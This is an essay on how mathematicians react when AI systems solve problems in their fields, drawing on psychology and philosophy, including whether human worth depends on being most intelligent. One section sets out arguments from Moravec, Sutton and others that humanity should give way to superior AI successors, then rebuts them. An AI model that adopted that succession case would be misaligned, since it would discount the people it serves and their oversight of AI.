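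Other mathematicians have reacted differently to a machine's success in their own area. One of ten results that OpenAI released in the summer was the first non-sofic group, roughly an infinite structure that no finite one can approximate. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken*, the result bridged a gap between two papers that Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom had published in 2016 and 2019. The pair quickly wrote a follow-up that simplified the result and built on it. Thom called the AI's problem-solving very clever, but said that the new concepts had emerged when people worked with the proof, so "it's not yet the AI that does it". He may have reacted differently from Zaremsky because OpenAI's result gave him something to do next, while for Zaremsky it completed the work. Thom also had only one such result to absorb, while Duminil-Copin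 had sixteen overnight.

Hampshire, the young mathematician with the spiritual crisis, does not mention losing a problem of his own. He wrote *The Dark Night of Mathematics* in late July, after language models had produced a run of counterexamples to well-known conjectures. He described severe distress and said that he was giving the effect "on the human heart" of a worst case that might never happen. Mathematicians can evidently grieve without having lost a problem to a machine, and one who does lose an open question may be pleased.

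### What they wanted from mathematics

Colleagues had tried to console themselves that even if AI proves theorems better, people can still judge the proofs, teach them and enjoy them. Hampshire finds this evasive and compares it to telling a novelist that she may never write again but is welcome to comment on other people's books. He thinks the point of mathematics is discovery, which he describes as one of the ways people have encountered the divine. Learning an old theorem can move him too, but only because he is retracing another person's discovery.

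Tasmin Chu, who is early in her career, had been working on a problem in percolation, the study of how connected paths form in a random network. According to Daily Maverick, she grieved for the years of quiet thinking she had expected to spend on it. Tao made a related complaint on behalf of graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, that nobody can "unhear a spoiler". After the Navier–Stokes announcement in September, he had written on the social network Mastodon that solving the problem this way had deprived mathematicians of "lessons learned, insights gained, collaborations formed". The New Indian Express' *What AI means for the fate of mathematics* quotes the post.

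Cédric Villani, who won a Fields Medal in 2010 and is a strong critic of AI, also cares more about the path than the answer, but he takes comfort from this. He told *Le Figaro* that the conclusion matters less in mathematics than how one gets there, and compared it to the television series *Columbo*, whose viewers see the murder at the start of an episode and keep watching to find out how the detective will prove it. Villani and Chu seem to want much the same thing from mathematics, but they disagree about whether knowing the answer ruins the search for it. Both could be right about themselves, since some people enjoy rereading detective novels and others don't.

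People who care most about results have more to celebrate. One of the October papers contains a proof of a weakened form of the Riemann hypothesis, and Kontorovich said a human author would have won "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked" for it. Abhishek Saha, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, spent a day with GPT-5.5 Pro on routine work that used to take him weeks. He wrote on X that he was increasingly "playing the role of conductor, rather than doubling up as the whole orchestra". He expects some colleagues to find boundless possibilities in AI and others to resist it to the end, like John Henry, the folk hero who worked himself to death trying to beat a steam drill.

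Stéphane Mallat, who won the gold medal of France's national research centre in 2025, regards mathematics as a way of thinking clearly, which people will need whatever machines can do. He told AFP, in a report that Vanguard carried, that mathematicians are better off than the farm workers replaced by tractors, because someone who knows mathematics can do an enormous number of other things. This is a good answer to a mathematician who fears unemployment, but Hampshire would still have lost what he wanted the job for.

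One person can also react in several ways. At the International Congress of Mathematicians in the summer, Tao was cautiously optimistic and compared the upheaval to the crisis over the foundations of mathematics a century ago, which left the subject stronger. In September he told AFP that he was "completely overwhelmed with an existential crisis in my field". James Maynard and 24 other Fields medallists signed an open letter that month against using mathematical problems as AI benchmarks. When Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, Maynard was excited and slightly unsatisfied.

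### The young and the established

Saha judges current models to be at least as good as a solid, tireless PhD student. This is good news for professors with more ideas than time, who gain assistants, but PhD students may wonder who will hire them.

The October release had immediate practical effects on mathematicians at the start of their careers. Tristan Humbert, who was applying for postdoctoral jobs, spent the next morning rewriting a research plan that had become obsolete. Chu had to rewrite a grant proposal due the following week. Hampshire, who calls himself an "embryonic" mathematician, points out that universities pay people to prove theorems. He suspects they will keep a few senior mathematicians to look after the machines and that he will have to do mathematics in the evenings. A senior researcher who replied to his essay was more hopeful about AI but agreed that younger mathematicians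 would suffer more, writing that the older generation was lost too, "but their seats are much more comfortable than yours".

François Charles, who heads the mathematics department at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, told AFP that he had legitimate concerns about how people will enter the profession but was "not at all pessimistic" about the science.

Most of the contented researchers here have secure positions, but so do some of the most distressed, including Duminil-Copin, who is in no danger of losing his job, and Valette, who has already had most of his career. A permanent post protects a mathematician's income, but it may make this kind of loss worse, because someone who has worked on the same questions for 46 years has more invested in them than someone who chose theirs recently.

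### Loss without inferiority

None of these people speaks for mathematicians in general. Proofs and Prompts had collected well over a hundred testimonies by mid-October, but people who had just lost a problem to AI had the most reason to write one, and journalists tend to quote those who are most upset. Newspapers rarely quoted mathematicians who spent that week teaching calculus as usual. There is a bias on the other side too, since some of the most hopeful people work for AI companies. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI hopes that AI will let hundreds of people work on one problem together, as software engineers do.

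More than 3,000 mathematicians signed the Leiden Declaration, which asks researchers to be open about their use of AI and to take responsibility for their results. Gowers broadly supports it but did not sign, and Hampshire calls it "a well-muffled scream". Someone could sign out of despair or only because they want better citations, so the number of signatures doesn't show how many mathematicians feel diminished. To learn how common each feeling is, a researcher would have to survey a random sample of mathematicians and ask separately about grief, fear for their jobs, anger at the companies and feelings of inferiority.

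Surprisingly few of the mathematicians express that last feeling, which is central to Hofstadter's testimony. Duminil-Copin does not call himself stupid, and Zaremsky's dinosaur story is about vandalism. Gowers worries most about the "possible destruction of mathematical culture", in which the literature grows enormously and no human community understands it any more. Even Tao, who describes an "existential crisis" in his field, doesn't say that it concerns the quality of his own mind.

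Steven Strogatz of Cornell comes closer. Daily Maverick reports that he has admitted to breaking down in several interviews. In September he told AFP that if AI systems chose to study the questions mathematicians find interesting, those questions "would be very easy" for them. This unfavourable comparison is more specific than Hofstadter's. In 2023 Hofstadter compared himself with systems that knew more and worked faster than he did, while Strogatz was talking about the problems that he and his colleagues had found hard throughout their careers.

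## Why being outperformed by a machine hurts, and whether the feeling fits the facts

The same explanation is unlikely to fit both Hofstadter, who felt inferior to language models though he had lost no problems to them, and Duminil-Copin, who lost sixteen problems overnight and did not call himself inferior. Psychologists and philosophers have offered at least three explanations of why being outperformed by a machine hurts, and these differ on who should feel it most.

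### Rivals, humanity and the shame of being born

In the 1980s the psychologist Abraham Tesser developed the self-evaluation maintenance model to explain why a friend's success sometimes pleases people and sometimes hurts them. The effect depends on how well the friend does, how close the friend is, and how much the field matters to the person's own self-image. Closeness includes similarity, so a colleague of the same age counts as close. People get a little reflected glory from a friend's success in a field that doesn't matter to them, as when they boast about a cousin in a famous orchestra. When the field does matter, they compare themselves with the friend, and the closer the friend, the more it hurts. Tesser and Jonathan Smith tested this in 1980 with a word-guessing game. Men who thought the game was trivial gave their friends easier clues than they gave strangers, while men who thought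 it measured important abilities gave their friends harder ones.

Suppose a number theorist whose self-image depends on proving theorems hears that a machine has proved the Riemann hypothesis. The machine has done better than she has, so how much this hurts depends on how close she feels to it. A language model works on her questions, in her language, and probably learned from papers like hers, but it has no career and no body. Tesser's model predicts that she will suffer if she regards the machine as a kind of colleague, but hardly mind if she regards it as a kind of telescope. She can also protect herself by deciding that real mathematics is something other than what the machine did, which is one way people change the standard for machines.

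The nurse may love the subject just as much. But thousands of people were already better at it, and she never thought of herself as a good mathematician, so she should feel little pain. The chef has nothing to compare. If his sister works at Anthropic, he should feel proud.

The chef's self-image is safe only as long as machines excel at things he doesn't care about. A system that is better than people at thinking in general threatens the self-image of anyone who takes pride in being clever.

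The second explanation concerns humanity as a group. According to social identity theory, people define themselves partly by the groups they belong to and want those groups to be distinctive. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) quotes the Stanford psychologist Benoît Monin, who says that people used to distinguish themselves from animals by language, reason and logic. A machine that is good at all three takes away that distinction between humans and everything else. Losing it could upset the chef too, even though he hasn't lost a contest himself.

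The philosopher Günther Anders described a third possibility, that people are ashamed of having been born instead of made. He called this "Promethean shame" and wrote about it in *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (1956), whose title means roughly "the obsolescence of human beings". In 1942 he had visited an exhibition of technology in California with a friend he called T. When the machines started working, T. lowered his eyes and hid his hands behind his back, as though they were too clumsy to be seen beside the machines. Anders thought T. was ashamed because engineers had calculated every part of the machines for a purpose, while nobody had calculated him. A person also can't be replaced with an identical one, as a worn-out machine can.

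Hofstadter's description of himself as a flawed structure that forgets and contradicts itself sounds much like T. But it is odd to feel this kind of shame before a language model, because nobody calculated its weights part by part. In this respect, language models are more like T. than like the machines he admired.

| Explanation | Who should feel it most | What should ease it |
|---|---|---|
| A close rival does better | People whose self-image depends on the skill | Seeing the machine as unlike oneself |
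| Humans lose what set them apart | People who value human uniqueness | Finding traits that machines lack |
| Promethean shame | People who admire perfect design | Ceasing to judge people as if they were products |

### What the experiments found

Monin and Erik Santoro tested the second explanation with a list of 20 human attributes. People share ten of these with AI, such as using logic and remembering things, while the other ten seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour and feeling love. They first checked this division with 200 people. They then had about 800 people read an article about either AI or trees and rate how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who read about AI gave the distinctive attributes higher ratings. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they report four such experiments with nearly 5,000 participants in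 all.

Santoro and Monin had also expected people to downgrade the attributes humans share with AI, but participants who read about AI still considered logic as essential to being human as before. People seem to have added to their idea of humanity without dropping the attributes that machines share. The experiments don't show that anyone was hurt, since a person can decide that love matters more than they had thought without feeling pain. Santoro and Monin also collected their data before ChatGPT became widely known, and a sense of humour may no longer look so distinctively human.

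Similarity between people and machines can also harm other people. *AI-induced dehumanization* found that when machines showed humanlike social and emotional abilities, participants judged real people to be less human and were more inclined to mistreat them. The effect weakened when the machine had abilities that no person has. A machine that is clearly unlike a person may therefore threaten human distinctiveness less than one that converses well.

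The best evidence on closeness comes from research on jobs. In *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement*, Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2019) asked people to imagine a company about to replace its staff with either new workers or robots. They randomly assigned participants to imagine either watching this happen or losing their own job. *People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers* (Reynolds, 2019) reports that 67% of the observers preferred human replacements, but only 40% of those who imagined losing their own job did. People saw a robot replacement as less threatening to their self-worth than a human one, but more threatening to their economic future.

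This is what Tesser's model predicts if a robot is a distant rival. It also resembles the testimony of the mathematicians, who expressed grief and fear for careers much more often than feelings of inferiority. According to the Technical University of Munich's press release *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people* (2019), the threat to self-worth was also lower when the replacement was a person who relied on technology such as AI. If this is true of mathematicians, losing a problem to Alpöge and Claude together should hurt their self-respect less than losing it to Alpöge alone.

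Most of the participants only imagined losing their jobs, but TUM says the pattern also appeared among people who had recently become unemployed. Big Think describes a survey of 296 manufacturing workers, a third of whom expected technology to replace them soon and still preferred being replaced by robots to being replaced by other people. These findings predate machines that can hold a conversation, which might seem like closer rivals.

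More recent experiments suggest that people take comfort in believing the machine is worse than they are. *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?* (Reich and Teeny, 2025) reports eleven experiments with 6,801 participants from the United States and Britain, who saw the same joke, story, poem or picture credited to either AI or a person. In the joke experiment, according to Kellogg Insight, those who thought AI had written the joke were about 15% more confident that they could write a better one. The effect was weaker in fact-based subjects, where people expect AI to be at least as good as they are. A mathematician in late 2026 has little reason to think AI is worse than she is, so she can't count on this comfort. Like the job experiments, these compared AI with a human rival. They show that people are more confident after seeing work credited to AI than after seeing work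 credited to a person, but not that they are more confident than if they had seen nothing.

Two studies are harder to reconcile with Tesser's model. In *Who's Better?* (2025), Yaar and Erel had 66 undergraduates count symbols on ten cardboard cubes while a robot dog did a similar search beside them. The dog finished before a third of the students, after another third, and at the same time as the rest. The students it beat had lower self-esteem and less confidence in their abilities than the other two groups, and they counted less accurately. Hardly anyone's self-image depends on counting symbols, so the model predicts almost no effect. Perhaps people compare themselves with whatever is next to them, whether or not the skill matters to them. But each group had only 22 students, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

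In *Me vs. the machine?*, Osborne and Bailey (2025) asked people to write dating advice either before or after reading ChatGPT's. Those who read ChatGPT's first rated their own advice as less authentic (d = 0.35, about a third of a standard deviation) but didn't rate its quality any lower. When Osborne and Bailey told participants that another person had written ChatGPT's advice, the order made no significant difference. Tesser's model predicts the opposite, since a person is a closer rival than a machine. People who knew the advice was ChatGPT's still considered their own more authentic, so the comparison hardly made them feel inferior.

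Research on professions is also mixed. *Comparing Human Ability with Generative AI* (Wang, Liu and Huang, 2026) surveyed 507 journalism and communication students in China. Students who compared their abilities with AI's more often were more anxious about being replaced (β = 0.42) and more motivated to learn to use AI (β = 0.32). A β of 0.42 means students one standard deviation higher on comparison were, on average, 0.42 standard deviations higher on anxiety, after allowing for the other factors in the analysis. Students who made more comparisons also tended to value their profession slightly more. The survey can't show what caused what, because anxious students may compare themselves more. It also measured how worthwhile students considered their field, not whether they saw being a journalist as part of who they were.

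Another 2026 experiment, *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes*, measured self-esteem directly, though it tested friendly chats with AI rather than being outperformed by it. Its 52 participants scored slightly lower after a period of these chats than after a period of journaling (2.63 against 2.72, d = −0.29). The data were only 1.06 times as likely if there was an effect as if there was none, which is practically no evidence.

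None of these samples resembles the mathematicians who lost their problems in October. Osborne and Bailey used workers from Amazon's online panel, Yaar and Erel's undergraduates took part for course credit or a $15 gift card, and the people who imagined a robot in their job still had that job afterwards. A task of a few minutes can't reproduce the loss of something a person has worked on for decades. *The Comparative Trap* (2026), a study of compulsive AI use, suggests that the frustration of seeing AI easily surpass one's hard-earned skills may be a new kind of comparison, but leaves it to future research. A better study would measure researchers' self-esteem, grief and career fears before AI solves a problem in their area, and again a month and a year afterwards. Nobody knows which problem will be next, so the study would have to begin with a great many researchers.

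### When a feeling fits

Explaining why people have a feeling doesn't settle whether the feeling is right about its object. Philosophers call a feeling fitting if its object really is the way the feeling presents it. Fear of a snake is fitting if the snake is dangerous. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson argued in *The Moralistic Fallacy* (2000) that whether a feeling is fitting is a different question from whether it is useful or morally good. A patient might be better off not fearing a risky operation, but the fear would still be fitting.

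Grief fits when someone has lost something worth caring about. Valette and Chu both lost work they cared about, so their grief fits even if mathematics gained from the results. It would fit equally well if a rival group had solved the problems, so it is no evidence that machines have better minds.

Grief can still be too strong or too early. A few of the October problems may remain open, and Hampshire was mourning a worst case. Fear is the fitting response to a loss that has not happened yet, in proportion to how likely the loss is.

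People can also lose something when the results stay the same. Milanova and Wang (2026), in *When AI Does the Work*, showed public health slogans to nationally representative samples of 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands. Participants found the task less meaningful if they believed that AI, rather than a human professional, had written the slogans. This reaction may be reasonable even though the slogans were identical. If part of what people value in a task is doing it with others, they lose that part when the others are replaced, just as a singer may reasonably care whether the rest of the choir is a recording, even a perfect one.

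Envy fits when a rival has something good that the envious person lacks. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, describes an experiment in which people trusted an AI less, and even rated it less competent, after it beat them at poker. The institute attributes this to emotions such as envy and self-doubt. If the players were envious, it isn't clear of what. As far as anyone knows, a machine doesn't enjoy winning, and it can't spend prize money. The fame from the Riemann proof goes to Alpöge, and the profit goes to Anthropic's shareholders. Envy of them may well be fitting, but envy of Claude is fitting only if there is something good about being Claude.

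A machine could also take first place, which only one competitor can hold. This hasn't happened in chess, because the world championship is open only to people. Mathematics has no separate league for humans, so when a machine is the first to prove a theorem, mathematicians lose the chance to be first, which is another reason for grief.

### Whether there is anything to be ashamed of

Shame fits the facts when a person falls short of a standard that properly applies to them.

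The first condition can fail without anyone noticing. Yaar and Erel describe an earlier experiment in which the robot searched the cubes in a clearly inefficient order. Most participants thought it had done better than they had, and their own accuracy fell. People seem to expect machines to be superior and can feel outclassed by one that isn't.

Even when the machine really is better, shame fits only if being worse than it is a defect. Strogatz may be right that the questions he finds hard would be very easy for AI. That would make him slower than the machine, but it would be a defect only if mathematicians ought to be as fast as the fastest thing that can do mathematics, and nobody believed that before such machines existed. Similarly, a surgeon isn't a bad surgeon just because her hands are less steady than a robot's. Better machines can still change what people ought to do, so she would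 have something to be ashamed of if she knew the robot was safer for her patients and refused to use it out of pride.

A machine can occasionally expose a real fault in how people work. The Jacobian conjecture dates from 1939, and Claude Fable's counterexample is easy to check. If mathematicians missed it because looking for counterexamples was unfashionable, they could fairly be embarrassed about how they had searched, though not about their intelligence.

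People who feel ashamed before these systems often hear that the systems learned everything from humans. This reassurance has some merit. Osborne and Bailey note that a language model combines the writing of a vast number of people, so its advice is closer to the wisdom of a crowd than to one person's opinion. Claude learned from Riemann, Stepanov and a great many others, and it is no defect in a mathematician to know less than all of them combined. Simmons finds it ironic that AI now surpasses people at the thinking skills that made it possible. In Tesser's terms, this would be a reason for reflected pride.

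Anders answered this kind of consolation by arguing that most people had no part in making the machines, so they can't take a maker's pride in them. That was true of T., who had built nothing in the exhibition. It is less true of language models, since millions of people wrote the text they were trained on, although each person's share is tiny and hardly anyone was asked for permission. A writer who objects to the lack of permission has a reason to be angry, but it isn't a reason to be ashamed.

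The appeal to human origins has a more serious weakness. In 2017 DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, which was given only the rules of Go and learned by playing against itself, without records of human games. It won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. If shame were out of place because the machine had learned from people, Go players should have been more ashamed of being outperformed by AlphaGo Zero than by AlphaGo, and there is no good reason why they should. The origin of a skill affects who deserves credit for it but not who is better, since a pupil can overtake the teacher who trained him. Developers increasingly train models by trial and reward, so the credit due to human writers may shrink, but people still won't have failed to meet a standard that applies to them.

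## Whether human worth depends on being the most intelligent

A person can accept that she has nothing to be ashamed of and still think she matters less than she did before the machines arrived. Hofstadter came close to this when he wondered whether people deserve to be eclipsed. The reasoning behind the thought seems to be:

1. Human beings have a special standing because they are more intelligent than anything else on Earth.
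2. Machines will be more intelligent than human beings.
3. So human beings will lose their special standing.

If "standing" means rank in ability, humans would obviously lose standing if AI surpassed their thinking. This is frightening only if "standing" means worth, and the argument then relies on the moral claim that human worth depends on being the most intelligent.

Even if very intelligent machines mattered, perhaps more than people, it wouldn't follow that people mattered less than before. When a couple has a second child, the first child doesn't matter any less, although she may get less of her parents' time.

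### Newborns and Isaac Newton

An adult pig would do better than a newborn baby on almost any test of problem-solving. A firefighter who could save only one of them would still save the baby, and which was more intelligent wouldn't affect his choice. Someone who believes that worth depends on intelligence could argue that the baby will grow up to be more intelligent than the pig, but doctors owe no less care to a baby with a fatal illness who will never grow up.

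Some people have cognitive disabilities so severe that they will never speak or count. If worth depended on intelligence, they would matter less than other people and perhaps less than some animals. Someone could avoid this result by saying that they matter because they belong to an intelligent species. But worth would then depend on belonging to the species, and being overtaken by machines would not make humans a less intelligent species.

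The premise that worth depends on intelligence also fails for people of unusual ability. In 1809 Thomas Jefferson wrote to the French bishop Henri Grégoire that Isaac Newton's superior understanding did not make him "lord of the person or property of others". Jefferson himself enslaved hundreds of people. He had suggested in print that Black people were inferior in reason, but by his own principle that would not have justified enslaving them even if it were true. The principle holds even if one person really is far more intelligent than another, and it's hard to see why it should stop holding when the more intelligent one is a machine.

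### Ranking people by intelligence

In *The Problem with Intelligence*, the philosopher Stephen Cave (2020) offers a historical explanation for why people find it natural to think that human worth depends on intelligence, weak as that premise is. Aristotle argued that people who lacked reason were slaves by nature, and that men should rule women for a similar reason. For many centuries afterwards, Christian Europe valued piety above cleverness, and kings claimed to rule by divine or inherited right. Ranking people by mental ability returned in the 17th century, when republicans wanted an alternative to hereditary rule and European colonisers wanted a justification for conquest.

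Later scientists tried to put numbers on the ranking. Francis Galton argued in 1869 that mental ability was hereditary and determined success in life, and he later coined the word "eugenics". During the First World War, American psychologists gave intelligence tests to 1.75 million army recruits. In 1923, Carl Brigham of Princeton used the results to rank races, with "Nordic" people at the top, and his work contributed to much stricter immigration laws. He later admitted that his analysis of inherited racial differences was baseless.

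This history is a reason to be suspicious of the principle, because the people who drew up these rankings generally put their own group first and so lost nothing by accepting it. The history doesn't refute the principle, since people can use a true claim for bad purposes, and Cave takes no position on whether intelligence tests measure something real. Very intelligent machines would be the first case in which the principle counted against the people who hold it. Cave thinks anyone whose privileges rest on a claim to superior intelligence would then have to give up either the privileges or the principle. Someone who drops the principle as soon as it counts against them probably never had a good reason to hold it.

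Cave suggests that people who already suffer under supposed superiors may worry less about superintelligence than the elite does. This is plausible, but he cites no survey that compares the two groups. It also fits poorly with the mathematicians who lost their problems in October, because most of them were mourning their work rather than a social position.

### What a machine would need in order to matter

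A being has moral status if it matters for its own sake. Unlike a stone, a dog has this status, so someone who kicks a dog wrongs it. Philosophers disagree about where moral status comes from, and their theories have different implications for a system far more capable than people.

| Source of moral status | What the system would need besides capability | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|
| Rational agency | Aims of its own and the ability to act on moral principles | None |
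| Sentience | Feelings, such as pleasure and pain | Their worth is unchanged, but others' interests could outweigh theirs |
| Being human | Nothing would be enough | None |
| Relationships | A place in a network of care | None |
| Degree of mental capacity | A rich mental life, with wishes and plans | The system could matter more than they do |

Immanuel Kant based moral status on rational agency. He wrote in 1785 that a thing with a price can be replaced by something of equal value, while a person has dignity, which is above any price. In his theory, anyone who passes a threshold of rational agency has this status. John Rawls, who also wanted a basis for equality, later compared this kind of property to being inside a circle, where some points are nearer the centre than others but all are equally inside. On this view, a superintelligence might have a much greater capacity for rational agency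 than any human, but humans would still have equal status.

In a 1755 book, Kant speculated that cleverer beings on Saturn might see Newton as people see an ape. Thirty years later, he worked out a moral theory that he intended for all rational beings, and it did not allow the cleverer ones to use the others as mere tools.

Kant's theory struggles to explain why beings that can't reason matter. In an essay excerpted in Mad in America's *Intelligence*, Cave writes that Kant called such beings "things" and held that people could do what they liked with them. This is a little unfair, because Kant condemned cruelty to animals, though mainly because it makes people callous towards each other, which leaves out the harm to the animal itself. Kant's followers also have to explain why newborns matter, and they usually appeal to what a baby will become or what kind of being it is.

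A system could prove theorems without being a rational agent in Kant's sense. An employee works on problems her manager chooses, but she also has aims of her own and can refuse an order she thinks is wrong. Language models refuse some requests too. People disagree about whether they do so on principle or only because of their training, and a better score in mathematics wouldn't settle that question.

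Peter Singer argued in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that moral consideration depends on sentience and that similar interests count equally, whoever has them. He drew on Jeremy Bentham, who wrote in 1789 that the question about animals is whether they can suffer rather than whether they can reason. By this standard, newborns and nearly everyone with a severe cognitive disability deserve consideration. A superintelligence would have no claim to it if it felt nothing, and if it could suffer, its pain would count the same as similar human pain.

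People could still lose out, because software is easy to copy. Suppose a company ran 80 billion copies of a system with feelings, about ten for every human being, and each copy wanted electricity as strongly as a person wants a warm home. A theory that simply adds up interests would give the electricity to the copies. This is a serious problem for the theory, but it comes from the number and strength of the feelings, and it would arise even if the copies were quite stupid.

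Singer also thinks that mental capacity affects how wrong it is to kill a being. He thinks it is worse to kill one that has plans for its future than one that cannot have any. Disability campaigners have protested at his lectures, largely because he believes parents should sometimes be allowed to end the life of a severely disabled newborn.

The philosopher Eva Feder Kittay, whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, rejects the idea that people's worth comes from some mental ability. She emphasises that everyone is "some mother's child" and depends on the care of others. On this view, machines more intelligent than people would not threaten human worth. But if relationships were the only source of moral status, it would be hard to explain why it is wrong to hurt a stray dog that nobody cares about. Attachment can't be enough to give something moral status either, since people get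 attached to cars and chatbots.

The view that moral status depends only on being human has a similar problem, because an alien that suffered as people do would count for nothing morally. A more reasonable view is that being human is enough for full moral status, but other beings can qualify in other ways. Machines might then gain moral status, and people would have no reason to fear losing theirs.

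Theories that grade moral status by mental capacity best support the demotion argument. Shelly Kagan defends one in *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019), where a person's interests count for more than the similar interests of a mouse. If status keeps rising with capacity, a being as far above people in capacity as people are above mice could count for more than people do. In practice, Kagan proposes a few broad levels of status, so that ordinary differences between people don't affect their status.

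It's not clear that any moral status is higher than the one people have. Allen Buchanan argued in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009) that beings who can hold each other accountable for their reasons already have the status of persons, and that a more intelligent person is still just a person. He found it hard to say what a higher status would be. This is some evidence that there isn't one, although people might be unable to understand a higher status, just as a mouse can't understand what is special about persons. Even if a higher status exists, an AI system would need wishes and a life that can go well or badly to have it, and its having that status would not lower anyone else's.

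### Dignity as a gift

*Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note from two Vatican departments, argues that a person's worth comes from being created in the image of God, so it doesn't depend on skills, achievements or success. This worth remains intact in an unborn child, an unconscious person or an older person who is suffering. The note warns that people who treat human and artificial intelligence as equivalent may start to value each other by the work they can do.

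The Vatican also argues that AI doesn't really think. In its view, machine "intelligence" means producing suitable responses, while human intelligence belongs to the whole person, including the body, emotions and relationships with others. It lists moral discernment among the things that AI "cannot currently replicate".

This second argument is riskier, as the word "currently" suggests, and the account of dignity doesn't need it. If worth is a gift from God, people would keep it even if machines did think. But Christians have traditionally regarded intelligence as an essential part of the image of God, which complicates this account. The Vatican answers that the capacity for understanding belongs to human nature, however well a person exercises it. That protects people with disabilities, but it relies on a view of human nature that many non-believers don't share. The Vatican points to human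 rights as common ground with them.

### Giving way to better successors

Some people accept that humans have worth but still think humanity should make way for something better. The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines "mind children" in 1988 and compared them to a new generation that takes over from its parents. Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for succession by AI instead of resisting it.

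Stewart (2024), in *The human biological advantage over AI*, opposes handing leadership of the world to machines but sets out the case for it. If machines become better than people at almost everything, standing in their way may look like parochial selfishness. Humans have also led the world badly, leaving some with plenty and many others suffering, so machines could hardly do worse. Stewart admits that handing over the responsibility might be a relief.

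The argument depends on three claims:

1. The machines will be better than people.
2. Whoever is better should take over.
3. People who refuse would be favouring their own kind without a good reason.

The first claim depends on what "better" means. A system may be better at achieving its aims without having good aims, as a skilled fraudster is. A worthy successor would need good aims as well as ability, and nobody has shown that one comes with the other. It would probably need feelings too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the phrase "Disneyland without children" to describe a future full of technological marvels with nobody there to enjoy them.

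Stewart himself replies that machines can never have the kind of goodness that matters. In his view, people know that murder is wrong because they can feel pain, fear and grief, and they can feel these only because they have a central nervous system, which engineers can neither manufacture nor simulate. He compares machines that express sympathy to psychopaths.

Stewart's conclusion depends on his claim about engineering, but he offers little support for it. If someone emulated a brain, as Chalmers expects, the emulation would have a simulated nervous system, and nobody knows whether it would feel anything. Feeling also doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since slave owners had central nervous systems too. Stewart has good reason to distrust a successor that has never felt anything, but he doesn't show that every machine must lack feeling.

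The second claim is wrong even if the machines are kind and wise. A family doesn't lose its house because a more deserving family would take better care of it. Cave describes how the Victorian clergyman Frederic Farrar used nearly the same reasoning to excuse the extermination of "primitive peoples", who in his view had added nothing to the world's knowledge, arts or morals. The claim that machines are superior might be true, unlike Farrar's description, but exterminating the Tasmanians would have been monstrous even if everything he wrote about them had been accurate.

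The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed the third claim in *The Human Prejudice*. He imagined benevolent, fair-minded aliens who understand humans very well and conclude that the universe would be better without humans. Williams thought that a person who agreed to help the aliens because their reasoning was impartial would have forgotten whose side he was on. Advocates of succession can object that racists also ask people to be loyal to their own kind. That comparison is fair if the loyalty is an excuse for mistreating others, but it is much weaker if people only want to go on living, which they would want whatever their species.

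These replies don't refute a more modest version of the successor argument. People don't have to want the human species to last for ever, and if it were going to die out anyway, they could reasonably hope that machines with good lives would come after it, just as someone without children may be glad that other people's children will outlive her. That hope doesn't require anyone alive now to make way for machines.

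### Blows to human pride

People have lost a special position before. Freud (1917), in *One of the Difficulties of Psycho-Analysis*, listed three blows that science had dealt to human self-love:

- **The cosmological blow.** Copernicus showed that the Earth is not the centre of the universe. People had taken its central position as a sign that they were the lords of the world.
- **The biological blow.** Darwin showed that humans descend from other animals, after they had denied animals any power of reasoning and claimed a divine origin for themselves.
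- **The psychological blow.** Much of the mind is unconscious, so that the ego "is not master in its own house".

Freud considered the last of these the most painful, and it came from his own theory. Scientific American's *Copernicus, Darwin and Freud* points out that he was not the first to describe Copernicus and Darwin in this way. Some historians also doubt that Copernicus humiliated anyone, because many medieval thinkers regarded the centre of the universe as its lowest place, far from the perfect heavens.

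Whatever people felt on learning that the Earth moves, hardly anyone concluded that murder was less serious. Darwin's theory had more effect on morality, but it didn't lower the worth of humanity as a whole. It helped some people take animals more seriously, and it encouraged others, including Darwin's cousin Galton, to rank human beings against each other. If machines surpass people at thinking, the moral consequences will similarly depend on what people decide to infer from it.

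In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (2026), Tanya Klowden and Terence Tao propose a "Copernican" view of intelligence. They first describe three ways people might retreat if AI matched experts at everything. A mathematician could decide that her subject is only the manipulation of symbols, so it makes no difference who does it. She could insist that human thought has an indefinable quality that no machine will ever share. Or she could accept that human thinking is obsolete and stop asking what it is worth.

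Klowden and Tao's criticism of the claim to an ineffable human quality applies to much writing about AI. People accept that humans have uneven abilities, repeat things they have memorised and sometimes succeed by luck, but they take the same behaviour in an AI system as proof that it doesn't think. Klowden and Tao compare this to the "god of the gaps", the habit of attributing to God whatever science can't yet explain, which leaves less to attribute to God after every discovery. Similarly, anyone who bases human worth on what machines can't do has to give up part of that basis each time machines become able to do something new.

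Their own paper shows how quickly this can happen. They wrote in March that a completely autonomous AI could not yet resolve deep mathematical conjectures, and in May an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. They were careful to describe only the current state of the technology, and they didn't base human worth on it. Anyone who had would have needed a different basis within about two months.

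Klowden and Tao suggest instead that human intelligence is like one planet among several. The Earth has no special place in the laws of nature, but people can still care more about it than about Mars, while accepting that inhabitants of other planets would care just as much about their own. Similarly, people can care most about human thinking without believing that it is the best kind or the standard for all others. Parents, for example, rarely love their children for being the cleverest in the school.

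The comparison is weaker in two places. A planet can matter to its inhabitants only if it has some, and nobody knows whether anything can matter to a language model. Planets also don't compete, whereas machines may take over work that people wanted to do themselves. Tao spoke of his "existential crisis" six months after the paper, but he could consistently believe that mathematicians matter as much as ever while not knowing what they should do next.

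## Whether discovery and understanding keep their value

Mathematicians' work could lose its point even if mathematicians themselves mattered as much as ever. Whether it does depends on what the work is for. When someone proves a theorem, people learn that it is true, at least one person usually understands why, and the person who proved it has achieved something.

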